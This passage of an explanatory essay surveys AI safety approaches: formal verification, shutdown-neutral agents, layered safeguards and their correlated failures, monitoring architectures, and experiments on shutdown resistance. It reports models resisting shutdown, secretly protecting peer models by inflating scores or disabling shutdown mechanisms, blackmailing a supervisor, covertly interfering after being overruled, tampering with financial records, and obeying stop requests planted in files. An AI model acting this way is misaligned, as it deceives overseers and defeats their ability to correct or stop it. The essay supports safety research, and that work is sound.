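*On Controllability of AI* goes further and states that nobody could prove a system safe even if it were. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, can seem to support this. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever opens a valve. The theorem shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

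To see why, suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever opens the valve. For any program P, we can write a new one that runs P with its outputs disconnected and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

But engineers don't have to judge every program. They can choose one whose behaviour they know how to prove, like the override on the tank. Rice's theorem also allows a verifier that answers "proved" for some programs and "don't know" for the rest. A cautious operator can run only the proved programs, but will then turn away many others that are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is often better to create a program and its proof together than to look for a proof afterwards. They favour proof-carrying code,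 which is software that comes with a proof a machine can check. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis.

In practice, nobody builds today's leading AI systems to be provable. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the inner workings of language models look far too messy for easy verification. They expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms, which AI tools would then rewrite as ordinary code with proofs attached, so powerful provable systems would generally not be neural networks themselves. This approach is highly uncertain, since language models are valuable largely because they do things that people don't know how to program. Putting a provable override around an unchanged network avoids the problem, but only where a simple override is enough.

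### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the work needed to verify software was reason enough to doubt the whole approach. Experts verified seL4, a small operating-system core, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as "gargantuan". Still, in a US military research programme, verified components including seL4 held up when testers mounted sustained attacks on real machines, among them a manned helicopter.

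AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the scale. Nobody has to read all these lines, because a machine can check the proofs.

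This affects the feasibility of the verifier more than that of the other two parts. A software library is unusually convenient to verify because most of its environment is a processor with a precise description. A proof about a library also isn't a proof about the AI model that wrote it. Still, agents break into computers through software flaws, so removing those flaws would deny a misbehaving agent some of the access it needs to cause a catastrophe.

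The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has moved in the same direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out in 2024 to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had cancelled a planned machine-learning phase because it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

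In May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together. She starts with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove the correctness of production-grade software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027. So far it has mainly produced funded research and a design for an open-source toolkit. Ammann names no AI system in her plan that operates behind a gatekeeper.

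Ammann says the change came partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This is a problem with the third condition for prevention, that everyone uses the safe design. Proofs were not found to be impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that proofs would make agreement easier. Once good specifications and tools exist, verifying one more system should take little work, and rival countries could check each other's proofs without much trust, as they verify compliance with nuclear treaties. Easier proofs do reduce the burden of making systems safe, but Ammann notes that as proofs become plentiful, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

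### Why an agent might resist shutdown

If those assumptions turn out to be wrong, people will want to switch the system off, and a capable agent might resist. Staying on is an instrumental goal for almost any agent, because it can't achieve its other goals once it is off. Language models have already resisted shutdown in some artificial tests.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would rather remove agents' motive to resist shutdown than deny them the means. In *The shutdown problem*, he points out that those means, such as web browsers, robot limbs and knowledge of the world, are much of what makes agents useful.

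The obvious way to do this is to make the agent value being on and being off equally, but that balance is fragile, as Thornley (2025) explains in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Suppose an agent gives 10 points to a short working life and 10 to a long one. If the value of the long life rises to 10.1, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If it falls to 9.9, the agent may try to get itself shut down, which would make it of little use. Theorems by Thornley and others show that, under fairly mild conditions, this happens to any agent with complete preferences, meaning that any improvement to either of two tied options, however small, breaks the tie.

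Krakovna and Kramar (2023) reach a similar conclusion about trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Some sets of rewards would lead an agent to accept shutdown in a new situation. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can revisit indefinitely turns any such set into one that leads the agent to avoid shutdown, if it cares enough about the future. If training never covered these states, both sets of rewards fit the training equally well. When there are many such states to swap in, most of the rewards that fit the training favour staying on.

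In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these rewards are equally likely. He argues that an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it never saw one in training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to an earlier theorem on related grounds, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do. Thorstad adds that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, which an agent that cares about people at all would take into account.

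These objections show that the theorems can't establish how likely catastrophic resistance is, but the case for Thornley's proposal doesn't depend on resistance being likely. He offers it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make an agent want what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He expects both tasks to be difficult because they depend on complicated human wishes. For example, manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance, but avoiding shutdown by pleasing the user doesn't.

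### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's condition is simpler. He calls a possible life of an agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory, and he wants agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST):

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

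"No preference" here means that the agent chooses between the two at random. This is odd but coherent. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No scoring of the three flavours can reproduce those choices. Thornley's agent would have no preference between a short life and a long one, however much either was improved.

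In the real world, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run. It can only change the odds, as in this example of Thornley's, where the agent cares only about making paperclips:

| Choice | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

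An ordinary agent compares the average number of paperclips and resists shutdown. Resisting takes a paperclip's worth of effort but makes the longer, more productive life much more likely. A POST agent has no preference between the two lengths of life, so it has no reason to give up a paperclip for a better chance of one of them. It compares the options within each column, where allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0, or 3 rather than 2, so it always allows shutdown.

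The agent doesn't choose at random here, because both options leave some chance of each length, so it isn't choosing between a short life and a long one. Thornley argues that competent agents always face choices like this, because an agent that gave some length a probability of exactly zero could never revise that probability, whatever it saw. He then proves that a POST agent that meets a few further conditions never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it is at least as good for the agent at every possible length, and better at one.

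### Training agents to be neutral

The training method rewards an agent for varying the length of its life. Researchers put the agent through the same small task many times, and on run number *i* it receives

*λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.*

Here *c* is the value of the coin the agent collects, *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths available, *a* is how many times it has chosen this length before, and *λ* is a number below 1. Suppose *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one on its first two runs. On the third, the most it can earn is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Because it can't remember its earlier runs, it can't alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

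*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first showed that this works for very simple agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown, then tested them on 200 new grids. The agents scored about 0.75 on a neutrality scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means an even split. They also collected a larger share of the coins available within their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, by 11% or 18% depending on the training algorithm. The researchers had not expected this and suspect that random choice reduces overfitting.

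The expanded version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from June 2026, tests two language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters. Qwen3 chose the longer option 99.5% of the time before training and about 49% afterwards. The paper also tests a kind of question that the training had not included, in which the model could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen3 and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

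A perfectly neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence when it is shut down, so the models learned the condition only in part. They come closer if we count only each model's most likely answer. Qwen3's most likely answer was to accept a lower score on 59% of the questions before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards, and for Llama the share fell from 53% to zero. But Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned a cruder rule against delaying shutdown. All the questions were multiple choice, and answering them is quite different from facing an actual shutdown.

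### What neutrality doesn't prevent

Philosophers have long noted that someone can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences by offering a series of trades that leaves it worse off. A capable agent might notice this and fill in the gaps, which would undo the training. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but for engineering purposes it matters only whether an agent can do it, and it can.

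A more serious gap is that an action can delay shutdown and also serve the agent's goal. If copying itself to more servers would help an agent make more paperclips however long it ran, neutrality gives it no reason to hold back. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers concedes that POST by itself doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents. But he argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making capable copies without the neutrality would probably take a whole training process, which people could watch for. A neutral agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing from those who might shut it down, which would make such behaviour easier to catch unless hiding required no sacrifice. Neutrality also doesn't prevent harm that an agent causes before anyone decides to shut it down.

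Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform poorly. In one of his examples, a game ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A conventional agent presses it and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same even if the extra steps were worth a thousand coins. He compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

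Thornley answers a similar charge with the case of a driver who refuses to pay $10 to have his parked car protected. The driver reasons that, whether or not he finds the windscreen smashed, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. This is a mistake only because he would rather pay and have the windscreen intact than keep his money and find it smashed. The neutral agent has no such preference between a short life and a long one, so it isn't making a mistake given its own preferences. That defends the agent's logic, but its owner may still want the thousand coins. Thornley also argues that neutral agents can be useful, since they act roughly like people who are certain that they can't affect their chance of dying, and such people could still do a job well. But they might not look both ways before crossing a road. Similarly, if a flat battery counted as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot would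 have no reason to spend a minute recharging just to keep going. The coin experiments don't measure how much usefulness a developer would lose this way, because they score each agent only against what it could have achieved in a life of the same length.

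## Whether several imperfect safeguards add up

Scientist AI, mathematical proofs and neutral agents all leave gaps, but not all the same ones. The Predictor might approve a command that a proved override would block, and an agent that got past both might still accept being switched off. The hope behind defence in depth is that one safeguard will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to this approach. They think it is the right one, because no single technique is dependable enough when the possible harm is catastrophic.

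### The arithmetic

Suppose a dangerous action has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses one case in ten. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,*

or one in a thousand, so three mediocre safeguards do the work of one excellent one.

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous actions defeat all three at once, perhaps because all three rely on a log that the agent can alter. Each safeguard still misses one case in ten, so anyone who tested them separately would see no difference. But about one dangerous action in twenty now gets through, which is fifty times as many. In general, if a share *c* of cases defeats every safeguard, and each of *n* safeguards independently misses a share *q* of the rest, the share that gets through is

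*c + (1 − c)qⁿ.*

In the example, *c* is 0.05 and *q* is about 0.053, which gives 5.01%. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness lowers this to 5.00%. Extra safeguards shrink only the second term, and the first stays the same until someone finds and removes the weakness the safeguards share.

### Measuring how often safeguards fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on agents' actions miss the same dangerous actions. Yang tested a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 sample actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed more, 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the dangerous actions got past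 both the rules and one of those two judges, about what independence predicts.

Yang also calculates how many independent safeguards would have given the same result as each combination. Two AI judges did as well as 1.2 to 1.6 independent safeguards, depending on the pair and on whether referring an action to a person counts as catching it. The rules plus one judge did as well as about two. Using judges from different companies helped little. Improving one safeguard did not always improve the combination. Extra rules cut the rules' own misses by about a fifth, but they added nothing to any group of three judges, because the judges already caught the actions that the extra rules caught.

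So it seems better to combine different kinds of check than to add more of the same kind. But nobody in this experiment was trying to evade the checks, and an agent that knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them. The rules also missed 53% on a set of mostly cloud-computing actions, which they weren't written for. Yang tried to show that the rules and the judges fail independently, but the data weren't strong enough.

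Safeguards can fail together even when different people build them, because some cases are hard for everybody. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 programs from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition with 48 programs written by 23 AI models, which also found substantial shared failure. It cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make it harder to rely on one advanced model to check another.

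### Training methods that share weaknesses

Dung and Mai look for overlap among ways of making AI systems safe in the first place, by argument rather than measurement. They take seven strategies and seven conditions, and ask whether each strategy would have a non-negligible chance of failing if each condition held. The conditions are:

- Cost: developers can't or won't pay the safety cost.
- Capability: AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
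- Deception: systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
- Spillover: training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a system misbehave much more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Judging: evaluating a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

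Three of the strategies fit easily into current training. Developers can reward answers that people rate highly, reward answers that another AI rates highly for following written rules, or have a weaker supervisor train a stronger model ("weak-to-strong"). In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result. The seventh strategy is Scientist AI.

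| Strategy | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | holds | may fail | may fail | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| AI ratings | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
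| Debate | unclear | may fail | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | may fail | holds | holds | holds | may fail |
| Iterated amplification | may fail | holds | unclear | unclear | holds | holds | may fail |
| Scientist AI | may fail | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |

(Three of the "unclear" entries are places where Dung and Mai's own table and discussion disagree: Scientist AI on capability, and iterated amplification on deception and collusion.)

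The three cheap strategies may all fail under the same five conditions, so a company that uses all of them has much less protection than three independent safeguards would provide. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, because poor generalisation is the only condition under which both may fail, but Dung and Mai know of no leading general-purpose system that uses debate.

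Scientist AI represents safety by design in this comparison. It does well in theory because it avoids the usual training process, where many of the shared weaknesses arise. Its main weakness is reduced capability, which would discourage developers from adopting it rather than make it fail in use. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and suggest that a publicly funded project might build it, since companies will fear falling behind. They leave Thornley's neutral agents out of the comparison, as a promising direction for later analysis, but suggest keeping that method in reserve in case resistance to shutdown becomes a serious problem.

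The analysis contains no failure rates, so the formula above can't be applied to it. Five shared conditions that each have a 0.1% chance of arising matter less than one with a 20% chance. Two strategies may also both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai call their work exploratory, and experimenters can probably best use it to decide where to look for common causes of failure.

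### Following a software patch through the layers

Training is only one place to put a safeguard. *AI Safety*, which Bengio wrote with the Australian computer scientist Qinghua Lu after the incidents of summer 2026, proposes an architecture that surrounds the model with other layers. People first set the system's goals, the limits of its authority, the harms they won't accept and the decisions they want to make themselves.

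Lu and Bengio use the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. Suppose the patch would fix a security flaw in a hospital server that holds medication records. It would pass through the layers roughly like this:

1. The model, working through planning software, proposes to install the patch. It can't install anything by itself.
2. A supervising Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, to interrupt an essential service and to create a new weakness.
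3. Independent verifiers check facts that need little forecasting, such as whether this is the right server and whether the agent has authority to change it.
4. The harness compares the results with the limits that people set. If the chance of an interruption is 3% and the limit is 1%, it can ask for a new plan, refer the decision to an engineer or fall back on a safe default. The agent might then propose installing the patch at 3 a.m., when few people need the records. If the risk is now acceptable, the harness allows it.
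5. A separate monitor receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. It never sends the agent anything, which makes it harder for the agent to detect and behave differently. It reports to people by another route.
6. An evidence store records the forecasts, the decision and the outcome. If the server fails anyway, investigators can find out which estimate was wrong, and other organisations can learn from it if they have agreed to share such records.

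This design mixes forecasts, conventional software checks and direct observation, the kind of variety that did well in Yang's experiment. But the layers share inputs. If the hospital's description of its network omits that drug pumps depend on this server, the Predictor and the verifiers may both approve the patch because of the same omission. The monitor may detect that the pumps have lost contact, but only after the harness has let the patch through. *AI Safety* describes the extra controls as "partially independent", and how much protection they add depends heavily on the degree of independence. The paper proposes the architecture but doesn't measure how often its layers would fail together.

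### When every part works

The hospital could also have an accident in which no layer fails. Suppose the harness approves the patch for the main server and, in a separate decision, for the backup server. Each decision is correct on its own, because the hospital can manage with one server while the other restarts. But both restart at 3 a.m., and the wards lose access to their medication records.

Leveson, who worked on the 1986 experiment, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an approach to safety engineering for finding accidents like this. It treats an accident as a loss of control over a whole system, including its people, rather than as a chain of broken parts. Its hazard analysis method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to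 AI.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to each controller. Next they examine how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. Finally, they trace what could cause each unsafe command.

In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways, and all four could occur at the hospital. The agent might fail to install a patch that the server needs, install a harmful one, restart the server at the wrong time, or stop the installation halfway. An analyst who asked about timing would notice the two servers and conclude that they must never restart together, a rule that even perfectly accurate checks on individual patches would not produce.

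Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular trouble because AI systems can act much faster than the people who oversee them. If an agent takes ten actions a second and an engineer needs a minute to notice a problem and press stop, the agent will take 600 actions in that minute, even if the stop button works perfectly.

Controls can also weaken gradually. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that shares its title with Leveson's book on STAMP, describes loss of control as a process that can become a vicious circle. An engineer who has approved 500 harmless patches may start approving them without reading them. The backlog shrinks, the hospital gives the agent more work, and the engineer has even less time to read, although the diagram still shows a human check.

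STPA has found hazards that less structured methods missed, but no method is guaranteed to find them all. Barrett and colleagues study only a simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains AI. They leave out interactions among several agents, and say it is an open question whether the method would work for a superintelligence. They suggest that even if it wouldn't, an analysis that finds no workable way to control a proposed system gives the system's designers a reason not to build it.

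### Defences in the outside world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a model often can't tell whether it is helping with something harmful. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Spam filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud even if the model can't tell the difference. Similarly, companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor think such defences would also work against misaligned AI, since a well-secured power grid is hard for either a person or an AI system to break into.

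They call the general strategy resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks and limit the damage. It has a strong advantage in defence in depth, where safeguards add more protection if they fail independently. A DNA company's screening doesn't fail just because an AI company's training has, so the two are less likely to fail for the same reason than two safeguards inside the same model. Screening also works against systems whose developers took no precautions, which makes it less necessary for everyone to use a safe design. By contrast, the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restricting access to powerful AI relies on a single chokepoint, which one cheaper training method could break.

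Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the internet. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the lasting response was better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than limits on who could own a computer. They acknowledge that this process was painful. Fifteen-year-olds knocked major websites offline, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended because governments have invested too little. They also concede that some measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

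The incidents of 2026 moved Kapoor and Narayanan somewhat closer to Lu and Bengio's position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want much more investment in controlling agents, alongside defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

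One objection is that resilience assumes society will survive its first serious failure and learn from it. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, and that AI can pass through the human level very quickly. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, warns that the answers will come too late, and puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If recovery is impossible, backup systems and emergency plans cannot help, and safety depends entirely on preventing the disaster.

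Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the rogue agents of 2026 were bad at hiding their tracks and attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm. They take this as evidence that warnings will come before catastrophes. It is some evidence, but agents that hide their tracks well would provide fewer warnings. Go is also an imperfect guide, because a program can get better at it without obtaining materials or equipment. A biological attack requires both, which gives defenders several chances to stop it. The argument that defenders will lack time is therefore strongest for a permanent loss of control to a far more capable system, where it isn't clear what would give them those chances.

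Different kinds of defence can be combined. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out priorities for safety research, gives societal resilience its own chapter, alongside risk assessment, trustworthy development and control. But defences outside the AI system can also share a common cause of failure. Windows worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software. If hospitals, banks and power companies all come to rely on one AI model to find their security flaws, the flaws it misses will stay open in all of them.

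## Experiments on training models to behave safely

Safeguards around a model are needed less often if the model rarely misbehaves. Dung and Mai could only reason about where training methods might fail, but experimenters can measure the failures, at least in a laboratory, by changing a model's training or instructions and counting how often it then does something dangerous.

### Telling an agent to stop

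In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. As Thorstad recounts, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

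Small changes in the prompt's wording made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Adding that they should comply even if it interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". A Google DeepMind team later eliminated resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to comply, which was to request the next problem. Explaining that the researchers would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system also worked, though this would be unlikely to persuade a system that valued its own survival.

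Much of this resistance therefore looks like a conflict between instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and that one task is weak evidence for predictions about catastrophe. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring, because an agent running an electricity grid would also have conflicting instructions, and its operators might not have found the wording that gets it to allow a shutdown.

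*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested newer models in more varied settings. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents working on programming tasks, then observed what the model did next. They ran 63,000 trials, combining seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten insertion points in each recording. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

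The researchers also ran a smaller comparison without the signature check, with 300 responses per model on each benchmark. In a third test, they planted a stop request in files that the agent read during its work. Here stopping is the mistake, because otherwise anyone who can edit a file can switch off the agent. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
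|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who sent a request, a model tends either to ignore its real operator or to obey impostors. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests and obeyed only one of the fakes when it had no such check. With the check, it obeyed every genuine request on these tasks. The signed version also named a trusted operator and reminded the agent how to verify the message, so we can't tell which part helped most. But all of these are changes to the harness that take little effort.

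In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Some agents wrote that they had work to finish. When Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must terminate, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The main weakness is that these agents could only respond to a shutdown request that had already arrived. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would have scored perfectly, and theorists of shutdown worry about that behaviour most. The agents were also pursuing only the tasks they were given, whereas the theorists worry about goals that training has instilled by accident.

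### Models that protect other models

An agent may also interfere with another system's shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a test of this by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and other Californian computer scientists, who placed seven models in a fictional company. One model had to evaluate another or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would get the other model shut down. All seven protected the other model at significant rates by inflating its scores, copying it to another server or disabling the shutdown mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the files described a good working relationship between the two models.

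The more informative result is that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its *own* shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. The prompts did not stress the importance of finishing the task. This matters because Google DeepMind had found in March 2026 that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared from such tests once researchers removed such language.

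The design is sound enough to show that the presence of a peer changes behaviour, but not why. Song's team lists role-playing, imitation of training data and an overextended idea of harm among the possible explanations. The scenario, with its fictional company and a trusted partner about to be deleted, also resembles a short story, so 99.7% is a poor guide to what would happen in a real office. Still, several of the layered designs require one model to report honestly on another, and this result is a reason not to assume that it will.

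### Blackmail, and how later models score

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional company's email. A model could learn from the messages that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. The researchers called this sort of behaviour agentic misalignment and found it in models from across the industry.

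*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic did next. Anthropic reports in a summary of the same name that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

That is a large improvement, but a rate of zero on one test does not show that a model will behave safely in other situations. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios built to resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5 stopped blackmailing people in the test, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the artificial scenarios.

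For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote new scenarios and ran each one 20 times per model. In one scenario, a research agent has objected on ethical grounds to an experiment on another AI model, and its team has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team.

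In another scenario, a company founder asks the agent to help conceal a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These results show that serious misconduct was still fairly easy to find in mid-2026, a year after the blackmail results became public. They don't rank the models, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct and refined them against particular models. A low count may only mean that they didn't find a version of the scenario in which that model would misbehave.

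### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's current approach centres on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains the reasons for them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". Does training on explanations change what a model does in situations the training never covered?

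Kutasov and colleagues give the best evidence so far. They experimented mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose pre-training ended before the blackmail study came out, so their pre-training data could not have included anything about it. They measured the average rate of misconduct across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

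Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted a temptation similar to the one in the test. Misconduct fell from 22% to 15%, a surprisingly small drop given how closely the examples matched the test. The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, using an extra instruction that drew out the assistant's ethical reasoning, and deleted the instruction before training. Misconduct fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it also explained its ethical reasoning. The result was similar when the two sets were the same size.

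The researchers also built a set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant has no tools to misuse and no temptation to do so. Yet training on this set helped as much as training on a set 28 times larger made up of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment.

However, the reasons had to be good. In the last step of preparing the advice, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, not much below the starting rate. So the benefit can't come merely from including an explanation, and some of the apparent effect of principles may come from better writing.

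In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, none of which targeted blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements from the constitution documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, though that round also rewarded harmless behaviour.

These results are decent evidence that explaining principles to a model during training affects how it behaves outside the training examples. But they come from one company, which tested its own models with its own tests, and a 19% blackmail rate is still high. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

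A model with firm principles may also act on them when its operators need it to be neutral. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI system had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers varied one sentence about what would happen to the label and collected 90 judgments from each model under each condition.

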